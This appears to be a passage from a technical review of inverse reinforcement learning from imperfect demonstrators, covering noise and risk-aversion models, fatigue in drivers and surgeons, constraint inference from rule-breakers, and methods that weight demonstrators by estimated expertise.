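A more risk-averse person should take the gamble less often, but above ω = 0.75 the chance rises again, because a sharper bend in the utility curve shrinks the differences between utilities. The sure $5 has 1.27 more units of utility than the gamble at ω = 0.75 but only 0.22 more at ω = 5, and the formula gives nearly even odds when the difference is small. An observer who sees somebody take the gamble a third of the time cannot tell whether ω is 0.32 or 2.

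Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, with either of the two most common families of utility curve, the same reversal eventually occurs for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone. In their alternative, the person's risk aversion ω varies randomly from one choice to the next, and each time they pick the best option for its current value. The chance of gambling then always falls as average risk aversion rises. This model rules out choosing an option that is worse at every value of ω, so Apesteguia and Ballester add a "tremble", a small probability that the person does the opposite of what they intended.

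They compared the models on 7,928 choices by 253 Danes. The standard model put average risk aversion at 0.66 and theirs at 0.75, with a tremble of about 5%. Among the most risk-averse fifth, the estimates were further apart, at 1.47 and 1.87. The standard model's consistency parameter, which plays the role of β, was 0.3 for the whole sample and 129 for this fifth, while in theirs it stayed between 2.5 and 2.9. β apparently rose in the standard model to make up for the shrinking utilities, so a fitted β from such a model is a poor measure of how erratic someone is.

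Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that the criticism goes too far because it demands a steady fall in some decisions where it isn't clear that one should be expected. They show that some standard models meet a more relaxed requirement, including one that compares certainty equivalents, the sure sums that a person values as much as each gamble. Comparing certainty equivalents also helps in the example above. The gamble is worth $1.93 for certain at ω = 0.75, $1.11 at ω = 2 and $1.03 at ω = 5, so it falls further behind the sure $5 as risk aversion grows.

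The problem carries over to IRL wherever a method feeds a curved value function into the Boltzmann formula, as the methods of Kwon and colleagues and of Ratliff and Mazumdar do. Take Kwon and colleagues' choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130, and suppose two people weight the odds correctly and have β = 1. One values money by its square root and gambles 29% of the time. The other has a much more sharply curved function, x^0.1, and gambles 43% of the time. A robot that ranked them by how often they gamble would wrongly judge the second person to be less risk-averse. The risk envelopes of Singh, Lacotte and colleagues are less prone to this problem because they score a gamble in the same units as its costs. When the alternative is a sure cost, widening the envelope can only make the gamble less likely to be chosen.

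The tremble matters for IRL too, because Boltzmann noise makes serious mistakes extremely rare, whereas real lapses can happen whatever the stakes. Suppose a driver fails to brake at one junction in 1,000, and failing to brake is as bad as losing 100 minutes. At β = 0.5, the Boltzmann formula gives this mistake a probability of about 1 in 5 billion trillion. An observer who holds β at 0.5 must conclude that the driver considers failing to brake only about as bad as losing 14 minutes. A model with a tremble of 0.1% can explain the lapses and keep the 100-minute figure.

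### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a choice is the most direct way to measure random error. The person who answers 30% of rows by coin flip gets 15% of them wrong. If they answer the same question twice, they contradict themselves with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%, however cautious they are, while a consistent gambler never does. Andersson and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1951 that documented such noisy choices, but their own participants saw each row only once, so their estimate of the noise depends on having the right utility curve.

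Asking people the same question twice can mismeasure their random error. They may remember their first answer and stick to it, which hides the noise, or they may learn something in between and change their answer, which looks like noise. Repetition also cannot reveal an error that a person makes every time, such as braking late because of slow reactions.

If tiredness lowers the late driver's β from 0.5 to 0.05, the chance that two identical trips produce different choices rises from about 1% to 47%. In principle, an observer could therefore see a driver become less consistent over a long day. But a rise in speeding alone would not show this, because the driver might instead have become more willing to take risks.

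### Hurried gamblers

In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) set out to separate changes in risk preference from changes in random error. They point out that if people choose the riskier gamble 40% of the time when calm and 45% when rushed, they may have become bolder, or they may be choosing more randomly, which pulls every percentage towards 50. A rushed person may also switch to a simpler strategy, such as comparing only the worst outcome of each gamble, which usually leads them to pick the safer one whatever their attitude to risk.

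In the first of their two experiments, 43 current and former students chose between pairs of gambles. Each person saw the same 120 pairs twice, once with 30 seconds to decide and once with two. In a pilot test, people had needed a median of 1.8 seconds just to say which of two sure sums was larger, so two seconds left little time for arithmetic. The model scores a gamble as

average payoff + r × standard deviation,

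where a negative r means that the person dislikes spread. A separate parameter measures consistency, and both can change between the calm and rushed conditions for each person. The model also allows some people to use one of three simple strategies.

Across the two experiments, people took significantly more risks under time pressure. According to the model, their choices became less consistent, but their attitude to risk did not change systematically. Slightly more people used simple strategies. An observer who only counted risky choices would have concluded that time pressure makes people bolder.

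In one experiment, people who made investment choices at a time of day that did not suit their body clock tended to take more risks than those who chose at a good time, but were just as consistent. A learner should therefore not assume that tiredness only makes choices less consistent.

### Tired and hurried surgeons

Studies of surgeons provide much more evidence on fatigue, though of a different kind. *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome* (Reijmerink, van der Laan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 134 studies covering about 1.7 million procedures. Most compared tired surgeons with rested ones in real operations, and the rest used simulators.

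| Effect of fatigue | Simulator studies | Studies of real operations |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 11 | 39 |
| No clear effect | 12 | 53 |
| Better | 1 | 9 |
| Some results better, some worse | 0 | 9 |

The studies of real operations used 1,068 measures of how patients fared, and 134 of them (12.5%) were worse with fatigue. If fatigue had no effect and every study used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 27 look worse. The excess suggests that some of the harm is real, but researchers may also have been more likely to publish results that showed harm.

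Reijmerink and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker results in real operations. Surgeons may try harder when a patient is at stake, which hides the effects of tiredness for a while. The measurements were also crude. No study of real operations measured fatigue directly, and 86 of the 110 relied on the time of day. But a surgeon operating at night may have slept all afternoon. Outcomes such as deaths and readmissions also depend on the patient and the rest of the team.

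Simulators allow closer measurement, but the studies are often small. Wong and Crowe (2024), in *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery*, describe a study of 15 surgeons doing exercises on a robotic simulator. Their performance was significantly worse after two hours and kept falling until the session ended. Le, Dadam and colleagues (2025), in *A well-rested scalpel*, cite simulator results in which sleep loss reduced technical performance by 11–32%. Their paper is an opinion piece arguing for limits on tired surgeons, so it isn't a neutral summary.

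By contrast, *Impact of Timing During Simulated Vitreoretinal Surgery by Trainees* (Markan, Tigari and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference when eight trainee eye surgeons did five simulated tasks in the morning and again after a shift of eight or nine hours. Their average scores were slightly higher in the evening on four of the tasks, but they caused 15 complications in the evening and 10 in the morning. With only eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the researchers assumed that the trainees were tired in the evening without measuring their fatigue.

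Time pressure has clearer effects on technique. In *Does speed equal quality?* (2022), 43 trained novices and 20 surgeons did four keyhole-surgery tasks with and without time pressure. When hurried, they finished all four tasks faster but used more force on average in each, and they made significantly more errors in one that involved suturing. The novices' performance declined more than the surgeons'. Li and Shu (2023), in *A commentary on 'Does speed equal quality?'*, object that this comparison is unreliable because only the novices had trained on the tasks beforehand. They add that all the forces were far below the 10.3 newtons needed to perforate a human small intestine, so the extra force may not have been dangerous.

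In *Robotic Surgery Improves Technical Performance and Enhances Prefrontal Activation*, Singh, Modi and colleagues (2018) asked each of eight surgeons to tie ten knots in a rubber drain, five at their own pace and five with a limit of two minutes per knot. With ordinary keyhole instruments, the time limit raised the median error in placing the needle from 2 to 3 millimetres. Median knot strength fell from 25 newtons to zero, probably because many surgeons ran out of time before finishing. When the surgeons repeated the experiment with a surgical robot six months later, the limit no longer significantly affected needle placement, but median knot strength still fell from 21 newtons to 1.

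These measurements cover precision, completeness and patient outcomes, but they don't measure how much danger a surgeon was willing to accept. A surgeon who places a stitch 3 millimetres from its target may have slipped, or may have seen the error and decided to leave it. Under a two-minute limit, even that decision would not show a change in risk attitude, because redoing the stitch would take up scarce time. To measure willingness, researchers would have to offer tired and rested surgeons the same choice between a slow, safe step and a quick, risky one, and make sure both groups knew the odds.

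Fatigue may well affect such choices. In Reijmerink and colleagues' review, four simulator studies found a decline in both mental and manual performance, and three of them found that mental performance fell more. Practised movements such as tying a knot need little attention, but decisions in a difficult case always need close attention. Worse decisions aren't necessarily bolder, though. A tired surgeon might as easily stop an operation that was going well as continue one that was going badly.

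### Letting consistency change over time

A learner that ignores fatigue can underestimate how much a person fears an accident. Suppose the late driver knows the odds but is fresh (β = 0.5) on half of the recorded trips and tired (β = 0.05) on the other half. The driver speeds on about 19% of trips overall. A learner that assumes β is always 0.5 will infer that the driver considers a crash as bad as losing about 1,280 minutes, when the true figure is 2,000.

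The observer could instead let β change with the time since the driver set out. A simple version is

β(t) = β₀ × exp(−k × t),

where t is the number of hours on the road and k is how quickly consistency fades. The risk attitude can have its own trend. With the score that Olschewski and Rieskamp use, for example, r could become r₀ + m × t. The learner would then fit k and m along with the starting values, choosing those that make the recorded actions most probable. Their score also avoids the reversal that Apesteguia and Ballester describe, because a lower r always counts against the gamble with more spread.

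To separate k from m, the learner needs some situations where the risky option is better. The table compares two explanations for why a driver speeds more when tired. The first column of results uses the usual crash probability of 1%, which makes speeding a bad choice. The second uses 0.1%, which makes it a good one.

| Driver | Speeds when crash risk is 1% | Speeds when crash risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
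| Fresh | 0.6% | 98% |
| Tired and less consistent (β falls to 0.05) | 38% | 60% |
| Tired and less worried (a crash now costs 1,090 minutes) | 38% | 99% |

The two explanations look identical on the dangerous trips. On the safer ones, the less worried driver nearly always speeds, while the less consistent driver often doesn't, even though speeding is the better choice. Ten safer trips while tired would usually be enough to tell the explanations apart, but no number of situations where caution is right would be.

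Detecting smaller changes takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risky choices from 40% to 45%, an observer would need roughly 1,500 choices in each condition, and would still have to work out what caused the rise. Olschewski and Rieskamp's first experiment had about 5,200 choices in each condition, pooled across participants. A single driver or surgeon will rarely face that many comparable situations, so a learner would probably have to combine records from many people and assume that they tire in similar ways.

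The effects of fatigue are also hard to isolate in natural records, because other things change as people tire. Roads empty at night, which changes the odds of a crash, and a surgeon's last case of the day may be an emergency. People also improve with practice during a session, which can hide a decline from fatigue.

Olschewski and Rieskamp showed that consistency can be separated from risk attitude in practice when people choose between gambles under two fixed time limits. They did not study a gradual decline over hours, or test whether a machine infers rewards more accurately when it allows for that decline. A study of demonstrators could put drivers through the same simulated situations early and late in a long shift, including some where the quick option is better, and compare them with a rested group that had practised for just as long.

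## Corner-cutting and inferring rules from people who break them

A driver who crosses a solid line to pass a queue, or a surgeon who skips a check to finish sooner, may know the danger and do it anyway. We can model this kind of corner-cutting as a trade. The person cuts the corner if

time or effort saved > s × p × L,

where p is the extra probability of an accident, L is what the accident would cost everyone together, and s is the share of that cost the person bears. Any expected fine is added to the right-hand side. The late driver who bears only a tenth of the loss is an example, because the time saved by speeding outweighs the driver's own expected loss but not the expected loss to everyone.

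Only the product of s and L affects what the person does, so we cannot tell from records of similar trips whether a driver thinks crashes do little harm or leaves other people to bear the harm. Comparing trips with strangers in the car to trips with the driver's family would help, because s changes while L stays about the same.

Filtering out noise doesn't remove corner-cutting, because corner-cutting is consistent. At β = 0.5, this driver speeds on 98% of late trips and would make different choices on two identical late trips about 4% of the time. A method that treats unusual actions as errors will discard the 2% of late trips on which the driver kept to the limit. Similarly, if most drivers on a road cut the same corner, a method that removes outliers will drop the careful drivers.

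### Inferring what is forbidden

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) separates the task from the rules. The learner is given the task reward and infers which actions the demonstrators treat as forbidden. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a traveller who can reach a goal by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion is on it, so the traveller takes the upper one. A learner that knows the traveller is in a hurry can infer that something rules out the lower bridge, even if it doesn't know about the lion.

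A driver who never uses the motorway may be banned from it or may dislike it, and the learner needs the task reward to tell which. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods therefore generally take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

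Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the Boltzmann formula to whole journeys. If the demonstrator obeys a set of constraints C, a journey ξ has probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 if it does not,

where R(ξ) is the journey's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the journeys that obey C. Forbidding an attractive route that nobody took makes Z(C) smaller, which makes every recorded journey more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probable journeys without ruling out any demonstration. There are too many combinations of constraints to check them all, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

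1. For each state, action and feature of the environment, it calculates what proportion of journeys would include it if there were no extra rules.
2. It forbids the one with the highest proportion, considering only those that appear in no demonstration.
3. It recalculates the proportions and repeats, stopping when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded journeys.

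Scobee and Sastry tested this on 100 simulated journeys across a grid of 81 squares. The algorithm found the rules that affected the journeys but missed a ban on one diagonal move that travellers would rarely have used anyway. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also marked three free squares as blocked.

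Anwar and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with too many states and actions to list. They train a neural network to estimate the probability that each action is permitted. An agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current rules, and the network then lowers its estimates for actions that the agent takes but the demonstrators don't. In one test, simulated robots that could run backwards more easily than forwards learned not to cross a boundary behind them. A rival method did equally well in this test, but the rules inferred by Anwar and colleagues also worked for robots with a different body or task, while the rival's were too restrictive for those robots to perform properly.

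Both methods assume that the demonstrators obey the rules. Scobee and Sastry point out that their algorithm cannot learn a constraint if even one demonstration breaks it. Anwar and colleagues write that human drivers try to save time but are careful not to break traffic rules, although speeding was common among the US drivers in Zhang and Steinbach's survey. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) keep the assumption in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, which starts from demonstrations of people or agents performing the task safely.

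### Eight crossings in a hundred trips

Suppose drivers cross a solid line to get around a slow queue on eight of 100 otherwise similar trips. If a rule forbids crossing and drivers always obey it, each of those eight trips has a probability of 0, and so does the whole record. A learner that only considers hard constraints must therefore conclude that crossing is allowed, and it would have to conclude the same from one crossing in a million trips. It will also predict far too much crossing. If crossing earns 1 more unit of reward than waiting and nothing forbids it, the formula gives it a probability of 73%, compared with the 8% observed.

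A soft constraint attaches a penalty to an action instead of banning it. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach in this way. If crossing saves g units and carries a penalty of w, the penalty that best fits the record satisfies

g − w = ln(8/92) = −2.44.

The penalty therefore exceeds the time saved by 2.44 units, which is 4.9 minutes if β is 0.5 per minute and 49 minutes if β is 0.05. So an observer who underestimates how consistent drivers are will overestimate how much they respect the line.

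If each driver appears only once, the soft learner also can't tell whether eight drivers always cross or all hundred cross occasionally. Recording a second trip by each driver would usually settle it. Eight habitual offenders would each cross twice and nobody else would cross, whereas if all hundred cross occasionally, about 15 would cross exactly once and probably at most one or two would cross twice. If the offenders are habitual, the inferred penalty averages over two groups of drivers and describes neither, so the learner would do better to set those eight aside and infer a hard constraint from the other 92.

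Even an accurate penalty only measures how much the drivers mind crossing. Suppose crossing saves 1 unit, so that the penalty is 3.44, and the drivers mind crossing only because they bear a tenth of the expected harm. The total expected harm is then 34.4. A car that adopted the drivers' penalty would cross whenever crossing saved more than 3.44 units, even though the harm would usually be much greater than the gain.

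Other methods define a soft constraint as a budget, a limit on the average total cost of a person's actions. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method for learning such constraints and warns that, with imperfect demonstrators, the method would probably learn different constraints that make their behaviour look optimal. In this example, a budget of eight crossings per hundred trips would make all the recorded driving look compliant.

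### Testing constraint inference with violations

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when some demonstrations break the rules. They made simulated robots take random actions while generating the demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the journeys included a violation. As this proportion rose, robots trained on the demonstrations broke the rules significantly more often. The most resistant of the four methods was based on Anwar and colleagues' approach, but its performance also fell considerably at 80%. It could tolerate some violations because a neural network can give an action a low number without ruling it out.

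Rules are probably easier to infer from people who break them at random than from people who cut corners. Random violations are spread across many actions, including useless ones, so attractive forbidden actions still appear less often than the reward predicts. People who cut corners choose the forbidden actions that gain them the most, and these are the actions whose absence would have revealed the rule.

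The same benchmark includes a driving task built from recordings of German motorways. Liu and colleagues used the recordings to simulate the surrounding traffic, but not as demonstrations, because nobody knows exactly which constraints the real drivers were obeying. For demonstrations, they trained artificial drivers to stay below 40 metres per second or at least 20 metres from other cars. Even though the demonstrations obeyed these rules, cars trained with the four methods broke the speed rule on 14–33% of runs and the distance rule on 19–41%.

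### Learning from trips labelled unsafe

If the records don't reveal which behaviour is wrong, somebody can label a few examples. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), start with a small set of demonstrations known to violate a constraint and a much larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour. If a proportion α of the unlabelled behaviour is bad, then

good behaviour = (unlabelled behaviour − α × bad behaviour) / (1 − α),

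where each kind of behaviour is a list of how often each action occurs in each state. Nobody knows α, so the method uses the largest value that leaves no frequency below zero. Suppose drivers cross the solid line on 8% of unlabelled trips, and known offenders cross on half of theirs. The largest possible α is 16%, and subtracting that much of the offenders' behaviour leaves no crossings at all. The system then imitates what remains.

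This works well if offenders do something that careful people almost never do. But the subtraction removes whatever most distinguishes the labelled trips, which may not be what makes them dangerous. For example, if the police had caught all the known offenders near one junction, the system could learn to avoid that junction.

Jang and colleagues tested behaviour that is closer to corner-cutting than random violations are. In three simulated robot tasks, the bad demonstrations came from agents trained to earn as much reward as possible while ignoring the safety cost. Filtering out inconsistent actions would not have removed this behaviour. Their method, SafeDICE, kept safety costs lower than four alternatives on nearly every measure without losing reward. The exception was the average cost of the worst 10% of runs in a pole-balancing task, where some starting positions made violations unavoidable.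 In a walking task, SafeDICE's advantage grew as the researchers cut the number of labelled demonstrations from 50 to 5.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that real trips rarely divide neatly into safe and unsafe. They use labelled trips that achieve the goal but break the rules badly, for example by running red lights, and unlabelled trips that break the rules to varying degrees. They train a network to assign each action a penalty so that a labelled trip usually has a higher total penalty than a randomly chosen unlabelled one. The system then imitates the unlabelled trips while keeping its total penalty below a limit. On simulated speed-limit and navigation tasks, they report that it outperformed the best alternative by nearly 2.8 times while earning a high reward.

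Both methods need unlabelled behaviour that is better on the whole than the labelled behaviour. If nearly everyone crosses the line, the two sets look alike and provide little evidence that crossing is wrong.

### Combining fast and careful demonstrators

Another option is to label examples of careful behaviour. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) collect one set of demonstrations that are safe but may be slow, and another that are fast but may break the rules. The system imitates the fast demonstrators as closely as it can while using only actions that the careful ones also took in similar situations. It ignores how often the careful demonstrators took those actions, so it need not copy their slowness.

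Seo and colleagues judge similarity by training a network to distinguish the careful demonstrations from a large unlabelled set. They set a threshold that accepts about 99% of the careful actions and rejects anything less typical of careful behaviour. They tested the method on 38 simulated tasks, with ten fast and ten careful demonstrations for each. "Safe" here means that the average cost stayed within the task's limit, so some violations could still occur.

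| Method | Tasks on which it was safe | Tasks on which it earned the most among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate only the fast demonstrators | 5 of 38 | 1 of 38 |
| Match the frequencies of both sets | 32 of 38 | 9 of 38 |
| DexDICE | 31 of 38 | 19 of 38 |

The method that matches both sets' frequencies was safe on one more task than DexDICE but usually earned less. DexDICE's main benefit was therefore better performance at a similar level of safety. On the nine driving tasks, DexDICE was safe on seven, while the frequency-matching method was safe on all nine but earned about a third less on average.

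Seo and colleagues also had one person steer a real wheeled robot around two obstacles, driving aggressively on ten runs and conservatively on ten others. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A robot that imitated only the conservative runs reached the goal in eight trials, took 36.0 seconds when it succeeded, and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. These results are encouraging but limited, because the operator was deliberately acting out both styles and everyone knew which runs were which.

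The method needs fast demonstrators who sometimes act safely. In simulations, it performed poorly when only 5% of the fast demonstrations were safe, or when there were only two careful demonstrations. It also assumes that whatever the careful demonstrators do is safe. If supposedly careful drivers cross the solid line on 8% of trips, the system may treat crossing as safe. Seo and colleagues report that the method tolerates moderate errors in the careful set, but errors would be harder to detect if the careful demonstrators all cut the same corner than if their errors were scattered.

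### Adding common sense from a language model

A system can also get its idea of danger from outside the demonstrations. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, developed a method for robots that carry objects past other objects, such as a cup of water past a laptop. It scores how acceptable it is to bring two objects within a distance d of each other:

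score = P(distance below d, given safe handling) × P(safe).

Both probabilities depend on the pair of objects, and a lower score means more risk.

The first probability comes from seven short videos of a person moving objects around a table, who was told to do so safely. If the person always keeps a cup at least 30 centimetres from a laptop, the score at 20 centimetres is zero. A network learns these distances and extends them to objects that look similar.

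The second probability is the prior, the system's estimate of safety before it uses the videos. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rate about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe) and to choose reasons such as spillage or electrocution. An image-recognition model matches what the robot sees to these ratings. The method raises the prior as the distance between two objects grows, because a very low rating would otherwise forbid them from being in the same room.

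In tests with a real robot arm, human raters generally preferred the resulting paths to those of two systems trained to imitate people. The combined score matched human judgments better than either part did alone.

The prior might limit the effect of a careless demonstrator. If somebody habitually carries water over a laptop, the videos make short distances look normal, but the score can never exceed the prior. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues did not test this, since their demonstrator was trying to be safe. The protection also depends on the language model identifying the danger. It can probably identify water as a danger to laptops, but it may be much less reliable at judging which step of an operation a surgeon can safely skip.

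The formula also leaves out how often the two objects would come close if nobody cared about safety. Estimating this rate would require unsafe examples, so the researchers assume it is the same for every pair of objects. If the person in the videos kept the cup away from the laptop only because there was more room on the other side of the table, the system would wrongly count that as caution.

### Who supplies the labels

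Jang and colleagues suggest that unsafe examples often accumulate naturally, such as recorder data from crashed cars. But crashes don't reliably show which drivers were cutting corners. Suppose drivers cut corners on 800 of 10,000 trips, and the chance of a crash is 1% on those trips and 0.1% on the rest. We would expect 8 crashes on the corner-cutting trips and about 9 on the careful ones. If crashed trips were labelled unsafe, more than half of the labelled trips would show careful driving, and 792 of the 800 corner-cutting trips would have no label.

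Labelling by conduct avoids this problem. A camera can record who runs a red light whether or not anyone crashes, but only because somebody has already written the rule and decided how to detect a violation. In the simulations, the researchers could use known safety costs to create or select the labelled examples. For real driving or surgery, police officers, safety reviewers or experienced practitioners would have to judge which conduct is unsafe. Practitioners understand the work best, but if they all skip the same check, they may label a recording as safe even though the check is missing.

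## Learning from demonstrators of unequal skill

Large collections of demonstrations usually come from many people, some of whom are much better at the task than others. A method that treats them alike learns an average of their behaviour, so researchers have developed methods that give the better demonstrators more influence. Most of these methods identify the better demonstrators by comparing people with one another. This works for clumsy demonstrators but can fail with reckless ones, because a person can take unnecessary risks skilfully.

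Suppose we record three drivers following other cars. At each of many similar moments, a driver either tailgates or keeps a safe gap. Two tailgate 98% of the time, and the third keeps a safe gap 98% of the time. Keeping a safe gap is the better choice, so we want the system to learn from the third driver. But all three drive smoothly, and nothing in the records identifies the third driver as the one to imitate.

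### Ranking and weighting

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function from demonstrations that somebody has ranked. It assumes that

P(j ranks above i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))),

where R is a demonstration's total reward, and looks for the rewards that make the given rankings most probable. On two simulated running robots, the resulting policies did significantly better than any demonstration. The rankings had shown which direction was better, and the robots could go further in it than the demonstrators had.

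The outcome depends on what the ranker cares about. Ranking the three drivers by journey time, for example, would put the careful one last. Correct rankings can also mislead if they compare the wrong people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small constructed example. Something similar happens if we add a fourth driver who keeps crashing, and rank each of the three above them without comparing the three with each other. If we score drivers by their average reward per decision, and the rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, T-REX gives the whole reward to tailgating. This is because two of the three comparisons favour a tailgater, so rewarding tailgating makes the rankings most probable. If we also rank the careful driver above each tailgater, T-REX gives the whole reward to keeping a safe gap instead.

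D-REX, a successor, doesn't need a human to do the ranking. It trains a copy of the demonstrators, adds random noise to the copy, and assumes that more noise means worse performance (Pan, Lu and colleagues, *Imitating the Imperfect*, 2026). A copy of our three drivers would tailgate 66% of the time, and a completely random driver 50% of the time. D-REX would rank the copy above the random driver, and so learn to reward tailgating.

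Confidence-weighted imitation copies all the demonstrations but gives some of them more weight than others. In some versions people supply the weights, while in others, such as a 2021 method that Kim and colleagues cite, the system learns them along with the policy. In the simplest version, the careful driver would need more than twice the weight of each tailgater for the learned policy to keep a safe gap most of the time.

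### Expertise as agreement with a shared policy

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate quality without rankings or weights from people. Their method, ILEED, needs to know only which demonstrator produced which recording. It assumes that there is one best policy, π, and that each demonstrator follows it some of the time and otherwise acts at random. With n possible actions, demonstrator i takes action a with probability

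P(a) = e × π(a) + (1 − e) / n,

where e is the demonstrator's expertise, between 0 and 1. Expertise can vary with the situation. The model describes each situation by the skills it requires and each person by how good they are at those skills, and combines the two descriptions into e. An algorithm then adjusts the policy, the skills and the people's abilities together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Each person's behaviour stays fixed, so the model has no place for somebody who gets worse as they tire.

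In one worked example, the best policy takes the first of three actions 80% of the time. One demonstrator does the same, and another takes it 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A policy that copied both equally would take the first action 60% of the time. ILEED can recover the correct 80% by giving the second demonstrator an expertise of 0.14.

The answer is not always unique. If there are two actions and everyone takes the first 80% of the time, they may be perfectly following a policy that takes it 80% of the time, or following a policy that always takes it, but with expertise 0.6. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the policy is unique if the observer knows which skills each situation needs and those skills overlap enough between situations. A person's expertise in one situation then limits what it can be in others. In practice, the method also has to learn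 which skills each situation needs.

ILEED did well on several kinds of unequal skill:

- In a robot task of placing a nut on a rod, the data came from six people, two each classed as better, okay and worse operators. Over seven combinations of these groups, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest rival that ignored expertise. With everybody's data combined, the two tied at 78%.
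- In chess endgames, the researchers divided players into five groups by rating. The estimated expertise rose with each group, from 0.921 to 0.933, although the model did not know the ratings.
- In a simulated course with three tasks, each demonstrator was expert at one and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED earned 0.70 on average, and the best single demonstrator 0.44.

With our three drivers, however, ILEED would learn a policy that tailgates and give the careful driver an expertise close to 0. The least skilled demonstrator its formula allows is a random one, who tailgates half of the time. The formula cannot describe somebody who consistently does the opposite of the best policy, so ILEED has to treat either the careful driver or both tailgaters as random. With 50 decisions by each driver, the records are about 8 trillion times as probable if only the careful driver is treated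 as random than if both tailgaters are.

The result is similar if drivers choose a following distance instead of one of two options. ILEED assumes that less expert people scatter more widely around the same choices. If the best policy is a single bell curve, and the tailgaters leave 10 metres and the careful driver 40, the fitted model would represent the careful driver as aiming for 10 metres and missing by 30 nearly every time. One reliable expertise label would prevent this. If we fix the careful driver's expertise at 1, the two-option model learns to keep a safe gap and treats the tailgaters' choices as random.

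### Personal errors about the reward

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) adapted the idea to IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. They prove that if every demonstrator contributes equally, standard IRL yields a policy that earns only as much as the average demonstrator. Their method, IRLEED, allows for two kinds of shortcoming. Each demonstrator acts on a distorted reward, r + ε, where r is the true reward and ε is that person's error, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with their own level of consistency, β. Demonstrators are accurate if ε is small and precise if β is high.

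The algorithm measures the gap between what each person did and what the model predicts they would do. It adjusts the personal errors to close each person's gap. It adjusts the shared reward using everyone's gaps, weighted by β, so people who choose consistently influence it more.

IRLEED also cannot identify a unique shared reward, because adding any amount to that reward and subtracting the same amount from every personal error leaves the predictions unchanged. The model could set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour entirely by their personal errors. To discourage this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large personal errors in their more complex experiments, but they do not guarantee that the method finds the true reward.

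In a simulated grid with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policies earned 30% more than those of standard IRL on average across 121 combinations of demonstrator accuracy and precision. In Lunar Lander, with demonstrators who were both inaccurate and imprecise, IRLEED earned 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator when learning only from recordings, compared with 0.84 times for ILEED. In an experiment with two Atari games, adding recordings of skilled human players to those of a simulated expert raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. But the human players had scored higher than the simulated expert, and their recordings were hard to learn from because the colours and frame rate didn't match the simulator, so the experiment provides little evidence about unequal skill.

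When IRLEED is applied to the three drivers with β = 1, a driver who chooses one option 98% of the time must value it 3.9 units above the other. With a light penalty on the squares of the personal errors, the best shared reward is the average of what the three drivers seem to value, which puts tailgating 1.3 units ahead. The tailgaters then have errors of 2.6 units each and the careful driver has an error of 5.2. IRLEED would correctly rate the careful driver as precise, but also as the least accurate of the three. To reverse the ranking of the two options, we would have to penalise the careful driver's error more than twice as heavily as each tailgater's, which amounts to specifying in advance which driver to trust.

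The average is a good estimate when people's errors cancel out, but tailgaters all err in the same direction. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the errors in the grid experiment independently, with an average of zero, so they tended to cancel out.

### Mixtures of good and bad behaviour

Because real mistakes have patterns, Pan and colleagues replace ILEED's random part with a second policy that the system has to learn. They model demonstrator i's data as

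data = α × good behaviour + (1 − α) × bad behaviour,

where each kind of behaviour is a list of frequencies, as in SafeDICE. Everyone shares the same two lists, and people differ only in α, their level of expertise. Nobody tells the method the levels or which actions are good. It works as follows:

1. It guesses α for each demonstrator at random.
2. It trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Because people differ only in α, these predictions can be converted into the probability that the action belongs to the good list.
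3. It sets each person's α to the fraction of their actions that are probably good, and returns to the second step.
4. If everybody ends up with nearly the same α, it starts again with new guesses.
5. It asks an expert to check five of the resulting labels. If most are wrong, it swaps good and bad throughout.

The last step is necessary because the data show two kinds of behaviour but not which one is better. The method also assumes that some actions almost certainly belong to only one of the lists. Once the robot has the labels, it practises in a simulator and earns a reward for actions that are probably good, while the system keeps refining the labels.

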